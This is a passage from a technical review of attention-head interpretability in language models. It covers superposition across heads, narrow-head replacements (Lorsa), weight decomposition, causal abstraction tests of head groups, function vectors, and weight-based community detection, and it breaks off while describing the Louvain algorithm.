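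Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with too few heads. The researchers generated data from five artificial heads with random attention patterns, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the result. The model learned one matrix that mixed the five patterns into two and mixed the five sets of value and output weights in the same way. The five artificial heads formed a regular geometric arrangement within the two-head model, much as features do in toy models of MLPs. This generally happened only when the weights were sparse.

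The two-head model received the five attention patterns ready-made and could mix them freely. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, through a softmax. The experiment shows that superposition would be worthwhile if heads could mix patterns this way, but it does not test whether they can.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, called a multi-token transcoder, with 100,000 features. An encoder detects a feature at the source token, a weighted mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns moves it to the destination token, and a decoder writes it there. Each feature has its own weights for the heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same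 error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. We would also expect it if mixing patterns simply makes the replacement more flexible. For example, several features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head has a pattern like that, because softmax weights are positive. Jermyn and colleagues weren't sure what the pattern was for.

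They also found signs that layers share computation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, on the head values of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there. Two layers that each copy the same tokens would also produce this reduction, so the result doesn't show whether the layers share one computation or each repeat it.

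In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model, although they suspected that it occurs. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are studied together. A known set of heads that jointly determine where to break a line does not qualify, because each of those heads is interpretable alone.

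### What a head does outside the task

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study what a head does across ordinary text instead of on one task. It shows the examples on which the head attends most strongly and breaks the head's attention scores down into learned features. It also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, where different behaviours may form separate clusters.

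The early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles years, split words and line widths is their clearest case. Researchers first studied it only for its role in measuring line width, but plots of its queries, keys and outputs each showed three clusters, one for each behaviour. Even the simplest behaviour, linking the two parts of a year, had an unexpected limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head linked the two parts strongly only up to 1986.

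A head can do several things without being in superposition with other heads, because it writes in many dimensions and can put each behaviour in its own direction. Later components can then read each behaviour without using another head's output. A neuron writes along a single direction, so other neurons are needed to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head uses a separate direction for each of its behaviours.

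A second head attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, so it had seemed to specialise in them. But none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and it also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. Its plots showed one continuous cloud. Its key weights bring together features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but all mark some content as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, selecting content the model is about to repeat, but they had examined only a few examples and were not fully convinced.

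A third head was easier to explain in a controlled test than in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Yet many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit this rule. In one, the word "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated "a". The researchers could make sense of this only after they found an earlier head that had written information about Zambia at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

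These cases come from one model, and the researchers picked them because they were interesting. They still give reason to doubt labels based on a single task, such as "Name Mover".

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives some evidence that heads are at least more specialised than MLPs. It compares circuits for pairs of tasks and separates the components they share from those found in only one. In circuits containing the top 10% of components, the shared components were overwhelmingly MLP blocks, while heads appeared mainly in only one of the two circuits. But a head missing from one task's circuit may still do other things on other text, which a comparison of two tasks would not detect.

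### Thousands of narrow heads

If one head can do several jobs and one job can involve several heads, a set of whole heads may be the wrong unit, because it would include everything else those heads do. The alternative is to use smaller units that span parts of several heads.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which consists of thousands of very narrow heads. Each Lorsa head reads one number from each token, averages these numbers using its attention pattern, and writes the result along one fixed direction. Only the most active heads contribute at each position, and training minimises the difference between their total and the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads of each layer, with 64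 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads of each layer, with 128 active per token.

Many of these units are easy to describe. In Pythia-160M, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from original heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, given "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits 4 to 6, and one to final digits 6 to 8. The two digit ranges overlap only at 6, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

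To measure how many units span several heads, He and colleagues divided each unit's output among the original heads and counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90% of it. Their main text says that about 25% of units span several heads, but the detailed breakdown in their appendix gives about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| one | about 1/2 |
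| two | about 1/4 |
| three | about 1/8 |
| more than three | about 1/8 |

The 25% figure matches the share that needs three or more heads, which may explain the difference. Both figures depend on the cutoff, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as needing at least two. At least half of the units still belong mainly to one head. For those units, looking across heads adds little beyond splitting a head into its separate functions.

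Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the attention layers it replaces, and He and colleagues trained it on text sampled from 800 million tokens per model. Most of its heads never became active. In a comparison of training setups, the best left 11.2% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Fixing the query and key weights at their original values raised this to 12.4%. Lorsa therefore matches the output slightly better when it learns its own attention patterns, so its units may not attend as the original model does.

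The units are not fully independent either. To save parameters, Lorsa heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each group is almost an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. He et al. could not make the queries and keys much smaller without a large loss of accuracy, and their early attempts to find Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition failed.

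Luger and colleagues object that some behaviours need more than one output direction. An ordinary induction head copies whatever token it attends to, which takes many directions. Lorsa splits this one behaviour into separate units, such as those for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Jermyn and colleagues similarly found that many induction features in their transcoder had nearly identical weights for the heads. Clusters of such features came in a smooth range of sizes, from narrow behaviours to broad ones. If features that use the same heads belong together, these narrow units together correspond to a set of heads.

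### Splitting the weights

Lorsa learns new weights that imitate a layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues split up the model's own weights, in the four-layer model whose attention pieces typically spanned several heads. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T .$$

As in the singular value decomposition, each piece has one reading direction $V_c$ and one writing direction $U_c$, but there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training then looks for pieces that the model can mostly do without on any given input:

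1. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The method weakens or removes the unimportant pieces, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.
3. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's output.
4. Other penalties favour few important pieces per token and pieces that are important on few tokens.

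The damaging combinations in step 2 matter when heads interact. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could miss both. VPD also removes them separately, so it has to count both as important.

The model has 24 weight matrices, which VPD split into 38,912 possible pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and on average 205 were important at each token. Each layer's query and key matrices cover all six heads, so one query piece can change the queries of all six heads at once, and a query piece and a key piece together can affect all six attention patterns. In the second layer, for example, a query piece that is active on some forms of "to be" pairs with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. A second key piece also pairs with that query piece, and its role mostly overlaps with the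 first's.

An explanation in terms of a few pieces should still hold when only those pieces remain. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different treatments, without the weights that the pieces don't cover. The last column shows what percentage of its original training the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
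| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces add up to nearly the original model, but the small subset meant to explain each token predicts about as well as the model did after 8–12% of its training. The loss is smaller than those percentages make it look, because late training brings only small improvements. Even so, the explanation could be missing any behaviour the model learned late.

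The explanation also breaks down under a thorough search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some combinations of these pieces can destroy the output. The researchers have not yet shown that the method works on models much larger than 67 million parameters.

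### Features as nodes and heads as carriers

Kamath and colleagues leave the heads intact and make learned features the nodes of the graph. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and expand each attention score over pairs of features, as one can over pairs of writers. They call the terms QK attributions. To find out which heads matter for a connection from feature $s$ at one position to feature $t$ at another, they calculate a head loading for each head:

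$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^T\, W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h ,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, and $A^h$ the head's attention from the position of $t$ to that of $s$. Adding the loadings over all heads in the layer gives the part of the connection that goes through attention. One edge between two features can therefore pass through many heads, and the loadings show how they divide it.

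In one test, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to judge whether a banana is yellow or red. In both versions, the features that indicated a correct or incorrect statement got much of their input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". The different answers were explained by which heads carried this input, not by the input features themselves. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did when it didn't. The same two sets also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

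Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism on the prompt about a yellow banana by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The first set of heads stopped attending to "banana", the second set started, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of even one such head changed the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. A graph of features without heads would omit the main step in this computation, and the heads that matter form two natural sets.

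In another experiment, the model had to repeat the name in "Aunt Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed a feature meaning "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of the most important heads, and the model guessed other names. This required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate, as backup heads do, so the number of heads needed for an intervention can overstate the number that normally perform the computation.

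Errors in the autoencoders carry over into the analysis. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model identifies the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, because much of the input from other tokens came from the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. An attention score is also a sum over a great many feature pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried to simplify it by pairing each query feature with just one key feature, but could not reproduce the original attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features.

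### Weight in many heads and joint computation

A unit can have weight in many heads without those heads computing anything together. For example, a VPD piece of a key matrix may have a nonzero part for each of six heads. In each head, the piece changes the attention score only to the extent that the head's query has a component in the matching direction. If the queries of four heads have no such component, the piece has no effect in those heads. The other two heads may both attend to the same token but move unrelated information from it.

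VPD also has no direct penalty for spreading a piece over many heads. A piece confined to one head would need zeros in the other five parts of its direction, so some spread is likely even where it serves no purpose. Removing the piece from one head at a time, and then from several at once, would show which nonzero parts matter.

When a Lorsa unit's output is divided between heads, the division is hard to interpret. The unit for "you" gets about half its output from each of two induction heads. The heads could be supplying two parts of one result, or each could be copying "you" independently, with either copy enough for the prediction. It would help to remove the unit's share from each head separately, then from both together, and compare the damage from the joint removal with the sum of the damage from the separate ones.

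But that test can miss the kind of sharing in the first example, where two heads together move 0.6 of A and 0.4 of B. Removing head 1 takes away 0.45 of A and 0.05 of B, removing head 2 takes away 0.15 and 0.35, and removing both takes away exactly the sum. If later layers respond linearly, the test shows no interaction between the heads, even though only their total has the correct proportions. Varying the input could reveal the sharing. For example, head 1's attention to A might rise from 0.9 to 1 in some sentences while head 2's falls from 0.3 to 0.2, leaving the total at 0.6. If the total stays constant while each head's contribution changes, that is better evidence of a joint computation than nonzero weights in both heads.

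## What makes a set of heads one unit

One reason to treat a set of heads as a unit is that their total contribution stays fixed while each head's share varies. Researchers also group heads because they have similar attention patterns, or because removing them together greatly reduces the model's performance. These criteria can select different sets. There are at least six such criteria, and few sets meet them all.

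### Six criteria

Heads have the same role if they attend to the same kind of token and write the same kind of information. Wang and colleagues used this criterion to define their head classes. Heads may meet it on some inputs and not others. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Its "correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and copy it to the output. On ordinary questions, their queries and keys seemed to encode a label's place in the list. When the labels were random letters, this only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

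A set is jointly necessary if removing all its heads at once damages the behaviour. Larger sets meet this condition more easily, so the damage should be specific to the behaviour and greater than the damage from removing a matched control, which is a random set of the same size, preferably from the same layers. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested for specific damage in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It ranked heads by how much more their removal hurt one type of prompt, such as arithmetic or times of day, than any other type. Removing the top five heads did clearly specific damage in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

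A set is jointly sufficient if restoring only its heads restores the behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues picked the 32 heads and 13 MLPs in Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on the answer. Patching the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered almost all of the model's performance on the first question. These components are only the end of the circuit, and they suffice because their outputs already contain the results of earlier steps. A sufficient set can therefore leave out most of the computation.

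*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which examines how a model assembles a word from several tokens, offers a smaller case with a stronger sign that the heads work together. Patching head 27 of layer 1 closed 17% of the gap under study, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above the 24% expected from adding the two results.

A set is minimal if every member is necessary. Quirke tested this by removing each of the 31 possible subsets of his five-head sets. In the Qwen model, removing a single head, 23.12, caused most of the damage to arithmetic, so the other four heads in the group do little. In the Llama model, the damage on questions about digits came from removing all five heads together.

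Heads in a set are interchangeable if any of them can take another's place. Swapping experiments on induction heads test this directly. Because the model still works when any one of these heads is removed, interchangeability conflicts with the simplest form of minimality, but not with Wang and colleagues' version, which removes other heads before testing each one.

Finally, a single variable may summarise the group. The variable's value would have to be enough to predict all the group's effects on the rest of the model that matter for the behaviour. Researchers who draw several heads as one box with one outgoing arrow in a circuit diagram assume something like this, though they may have checked only that the heads look alike.

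### When a simple causal model fits a detailed one

The theory of causal abstraction makes this last criterion exact. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses an election as an example. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. The simple model has three groups of 33 voters who respond to advertisements in the same way, with one variable for each group's total vote. It can predict the effect of running an advertisement. But fixing one person's vote has no counterpart in the simple model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 people.

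Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply the theory to neural networks. The detailed model $L$ is the network, whose variables could be the outputs of its heads. The simple model $H$ is an algorithm that the network might implement. An alignment between them has two parts:

1. A partition gives each variable $X$ of the algorithm its own set $\Pi_X$ of network variables. The sets must not overlap. Any network variables left over go into a separate set, which the algorithm ignores.
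2. A map $\pi_X$ converts the values of the variables in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$.

Together, the maps give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

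for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm, where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the state that results from the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

Responding to interventions as a proposed algorithm would is a much stronger requirement than giving the same answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every answer right but responds to an intervention differently from the algorithm proposed for it.

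Beckers and Halpern also warn against replacing variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes. Circuit researchers often add up the outputs of heads. This is safe for heads in the same layer that write at the same position, because later components receive only their sum. But if head 9.9 writes a little more and head 10.0 writes the same amount less, the sum is unchanged while the other heads in layer 10 receive a different input, because they can read the output of 9.9 but not that of 10.0.

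### An interchange intervention on two heads

Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input, take the values of one set $\Pi_X$, and insert them into a run on a base input. This is patching with a prediction, derived from the algorithm, of what the output should become.

Of the two heads that compute XOR together, A writes 1 if it finds a 1, B writes 1 if it finds a 0, and each writes 0 otherwise. The model is then given two pairs of bits and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal bits or both contain different bits. (Geiger and colleagues use a version with shapes.) The proposed algorithm computes whether the bits in the first pair differ ($D_1$) and whether those in the second pair differ ($D_2$), then answers yes if $D_1 = D_2$. The alignment assigns heads A and B to $D_1$, and their outputs sum to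 1 if the bits are the same and 2 if they differ. Other heads compute $D_2$.

1. The base input is 00 01. A writes 0 and B writes 1, so $D_1$ is "same". The second pair differs, so the answer is no.
2. The source input is 01 11. A and B both write 1, so $D_1$ is "differ". The second pair is the same, so the answer is again no.
3. In the algorithm, put the source's $D_1$ into the base run. Both pairs now count as different, and the answer becomes yes.
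4. In the network, put the source's outputs of A and B into the base run. Their sum becomes 2. If the alignment is right, the network also answers yes.

Both inputs originally led to no, so the patch can't have produced a yes by carrying over the source's answer.

Patching one head at a time gives misleading results. With the same base input and a source whose first pair is 11, $D_1$ is "same" for both inputs, so the swap should change nothing. Swapping both heads keeps the sum at 1, as expected. But swapping only A raises it to 2, which means "differ" and is true of neither input. Swapping only B lowers it to 0, which never occurs on a real input and has no meaning in the algorithm.

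Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Over all possible inputs, swapping both heads scores 100%, swapping either head alone scores 69% (assuming that later layers treat a sum of 0 as "same"), and swapping nothing scores 50%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also counts each match as evidence for the algorithm. But adding a third head that does nothing would leave the score at 100%, so minimality has to be tested separately.

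### Function vectors

The best-known attempt to summarise a group of heads in a real model is the function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. After several pairs of words with opposite meanings and one new word, for instance, the model should give the opposite of the new word. They looked for the heads that carry information about which task it is:

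1. Run the model on many prompts for task $t$ and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ of layer $\ell$ $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
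4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages as the set $\mathcal{A}$.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t_{\ell j} .$$

The set contained 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The heads are the same for every task, and only the vector changes. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

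| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures are averages over six tasks and count only questions the model could answer when given ten good examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the function vector brought GPT-J to only 9.5% accuracy without examples, so selecting heads helped a great deal.

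The vector can change the model's output even when it contradicts the prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% with it.

This is good evidence that one vector can stand in for the group, at least on simple tasks. It is more impressive because the heads come from several layers, where adding up outputs can go wrong. The evidence that these are exactly the right heads is weaker. Step 3 denoises one head at a time, which can miss a head that has an effect only in combination with another. Todd and colleagues also set the number of heads roughly in proportion to model size, which doesn't show that every head in the set is needed.

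*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages the same score over 37 tasks to identify "FV heads", which it distinguishes from induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selects heads without patching, by how much their outputs on a task differ from their average outputs over ordinary text. It builds the function vector from these differences instead of the raw outputs.

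The vector explains little about how the model performs the task. Adding it in late layers has much less effect than adding it earlier, so Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers later nonlinear computation, which still needs an explanation.

It is also unclear what the vector contains. Decoding it directly into logits gives plural nouns for the pluralization task but nonsense for translation into French. When Todd and colleagues built a new antonym vector that matched the original's top 100 decoded tokens, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise argues that function vectors work in ways this decoding doesn't capture.

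Combining vectors has mixed results. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the result named the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic for translating the last word into French reached 6%, while a vector taken from examples of that task reached 16%.

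Later work found further limits. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective function vectors tended to appear only at certain colons in the prompt, such as the one just before the answer. The researchers could not get function vectors to work without examples in Gemma 3 models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adapted to track a changing state. Vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the format in which the model usually writes out the task, so the researchers used five heads to compute new vectors from text in that format. A vector that makes a model do a task may therefore differ from the information the model uses when it does the task unprompted.

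### Four hard cases

Heads can be active on the same tokens, and even write similar information, without any later component using it. Such heads may share a role, but they fail the test of joint necessity. They could still pass a sufficiency test, so it is risky to rely on sufficiency alone. Quirke cites earlier work in which a patch changed the output through a dormant pathway that the model didn't normally use for the behaviour.

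The Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small partly cancel each other, so removing both classes can change the logit difference by less than removing one of them, which could make the larger set look unimportant. Two groups joined by an edge represent these heads better than a single variable for the net push towards the right name, because what Negative Name Mover 10.7 does depends on the Name Movers. One group might still be enough if we only want to know how confident the final answer is, since Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident.

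A previous-token head and an induction head have different roles and can't replace each other. In the minimal circuit, however, each is necessary, the pair is sufficient, and one variable summarises their output, namely the token that followed the current token last time. The heads can therefore be correctly described as either one unit or two, depending on the algorithm we compare them with. They form one set if the algorithm has a single step, "find the token that followed". If it has separate steps for marking each token's predecessor and finding a match, each head is its own set, and we can check the K-composition edge between them. Treating the pair as one unit is reasonable for studying what uses the prediction, but not for studying how the model makes it.

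A head that belongs to two groups causes a deeper problem, because the sets in a partition can't overlap. Beckers and Halpern give an example with a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Both counts include the top-left quarter. Fixing one count means setting every pixel in its half, including that quarter, which limits the values the other count can take. One can set the two counts together, or replace them with a single count over both halves. Likewise, patching one of two groups that share a head also changes the other, and merging the groups loses the distinction between them.

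Geiger and colleagues call this a shortcoming of the earlier theory, because features in neural networks are usually spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They solve it by first changing coordinates, for example by rotating the activation space, and then partitioning the new coordinates. If a head writes in 64 dimensions, some directions could belong to one group and the rest to another, and an interchange intervention would swap only one group's directions. This works only if the head's different functions use separate directions, and it means the units are no longer whole heads. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of a looser kind of abstraction whose variables don't correspond to separate clusters.

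### Head groups and other sets of heads

Several other kinds of set in this literature resemble a head group. One is a community, a set of heads that a clustering algorithm finds to be more strongly linked to each other than to other heads.

| Set | Why its heads are together | What would still have to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | they run in parallel on the same input | that they work on the same thing |
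| Key-value group | they share key and value weights | that their separate queries serve one function |
| Head class | they play the same role in a task | that they act jointly, not just alike |
| Community | the chosen measure links them strongly | that the links matter to some behaviour |
| Circuit | the behaviour depends on them | which of its heads form units within it |
| Head group | researchers treat them as one unit | whichever criteria that treatment relies on |

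The same set of heads can be of several kinds. The heads behind function vectors may form a head class because they score highly on the same test, and their summed output is a reason to treat them as a head group too. A whole circuit, such as the previous-token and induction heads together, can also be a single unit if the algorithm is described coarsely enough.

### Can any set count as a unit?

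We can merge any set of heads, from a pair to a whole circuit, into one variable whose value is the complete list of their outputs. Geiger and colleagues call this a variable merge. If it were enough to make the heads a unit, the word would mean little, because a merge alone keeps every detail and so explains very little. They show that every alignment combines a variable merge with two other operations, ignoring some variables and merging some values.

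Merging values amounts to a testable claim. In the XOR example, the outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both mean "same", so exchanging one for the other must not affect the answer. Exchanging either for (1, 1) must affect it as the algorithm predicts. The hypothesis that a group's variable has two values is much stronger than the hypothesis that it has thousands of dimensions.

Joint necessity fails if removing matched control heads does as much damage as removing the set. Joint sufficiency fails if restoring the set doesn't bring the behaviour back, and interchangeability fails if replacing one member with another changes the result. Quirke's five heads for arithmetic in Qwen come close to failing minimality. The correct-letter heads partly lose their supposed role when the labels change.

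Quirke also found a case that passed several tests but failed the most important one. Removing five heads from the Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about times of day by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other types of prompt. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Patching this head from an addition question into a subtraction question made the model favour the addition question's answer by 1.209, as expected if the head carries the operation (addition or subtraction). But patching from another subtraction question, which should then have changed nothing, raised the log-probability of that question's answer by 1.338. The head carries information about the prompt that the model uses, but the patching gave no evidence of a separate variable for the operation.

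None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and it might miss some variables. It detected known function vectors when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt already specified a different task, Quirke could check the method only in small models trained for the purpose, and the method found a transferable state in one of three.

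## Finding head groups from the weights

Interventions can test whether a set of heads is a unit, but someone has to propose the set first, because even GPT-2 small has too many sets to test them all. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, an August 2026 preprint, Richard Zhe Wang gets candidates from the weights. He measures how well each head can read each earlier head, draws an edge where the coupling is exceptional, and divides the resulting graph into communities with a clustering algorithm. He uses a task only in the last step, when he removes one community and measures the damage.

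He measures connections with the composition score $C$, which he extends to MLP neurons and to the embedding and unembedding matrices. He applies it to seven models from three families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate connections, of which 28,512 run between heads (9,504 pairs with three types of composition each). Rearranging the formula avoids multiplying full-sized matrices, so computing the whole map takes 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

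### How much coupling chance produces

A composition score means little unless we know what two unrelated heads would score. The squared score is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell} .$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. Each set of shares sums to one.

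The chance level of $C^2$ is its average when the writer is rotated at random in a residual stream with $d$ dimensions. The squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. For a random direction, they all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages $1/d$, whatever the weights. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the chance level is exactly $1/768$, or about 0.0013.

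The random variation around this level does depend on the strengths, but it also has an exact formula. This gives each pair a z-score, the number of standard deviations between its $C^2$ and the chance level. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

| Composition | Pairs at least 2 above chance | Pairs at least 2 below chance |
|---|---|---|
| K | 55% | 34% |
| Q | 61% | 27% |
| V | 25% | 65% |

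Averaged over the three types of composition, 70–89% of head pairs in each of the seven models are at least two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% are that far from chance on either side. In Pythia-160M, most K- and Q-composition pairs were above chance after 1,000 training steps, and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

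These percentages can mislead because the test detects tiny departures from chance. For the pair 4.7 → 8.10, a score of zero would be 36 standard deviations below the chance level, so one standard deviation is only about 3% of that level, and a $C^2$ 6% above chance would count as high. The pair's z-score of 15.7 corresponds to a $C^2$ only about 44% above chance. Random variation is small because each head has 64 directions, so the score averages over thousands of angles. If training makes heads favour some directions of the stream even slightly, most pairs will differ detectably from chance.

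### Choosing the edges

Chance is therefore a poor standard for choosing edges. On average over the three types, 47% of the head pairs in GPT-2 small are at least two standard deviations above it, so the graph would contain nearly half of all possible edges. Richard Wang instead asks which pairs are unusual among trained pairs of the same kind:

1. Divide the candidates into 33 groups by type of composition and by the number of layers between writer and reader.
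2. Find the median score in each group, and estimate the spread from the typical distance to that median.
3. Express each score as a number of these spreads above the median, and convert it into a p-value.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cutoff so that no more than 5% of the selected edges should be false on average.

This selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates. The median matters because a few very strong edges inflate the standard deviation. Using the mean and standard deviation instead removed 61% of these edges. A different robust estimate of the spread selected 987 edges, all but one of them among the original 1,051.

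A "false" edge in this procedure is one whose score fits the distribution of most scores in its group, which is assumed to be roughly bell-shaped. The 5% figure doesn't measure how many edges the model uses.

The grouping also complicates the paper's finding that communication is long-range. About 6% of pairs in adjacent layers have an edge, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. But the procedure compares distant pairs only with other distant pairs, so these figures show that outliers are more common among distant pairs, not that distant pairs have stronger connections. A distant pair with an edge could have a lower composition score than an adjacent pair without one.

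### From edges to five communities

The clustering ignores edge direction. It links two heads if at least one edge joins them, and weights the link from 1 to 3 by the number of composition types selected. In GPT-2 small, 133 of the 144 heads form one connected graph with 717 links.

The clustering method is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It looks for a division of the graph with high modularity:

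$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{k_c}{2m}\right)^2\right] .$$

For each community $c$, $w_c$ is the weight of the links inside it, $k_c$ is the sum of its heads' total link weights, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The first term is the share of all link weight that falls inside the community. The subtracted term is roughly the share we would expect if links fell at random but each head kept its total. Modularity is therefore high when communities contain more link weight than expected. The algorithm works as follows:

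1. Put each head in a community of its own.
2. Go through the heads, moving each one to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, if any move raises it. Repeat until no single move helps.
3. Turn each community into one node, add up the links between them, and return to step 2.

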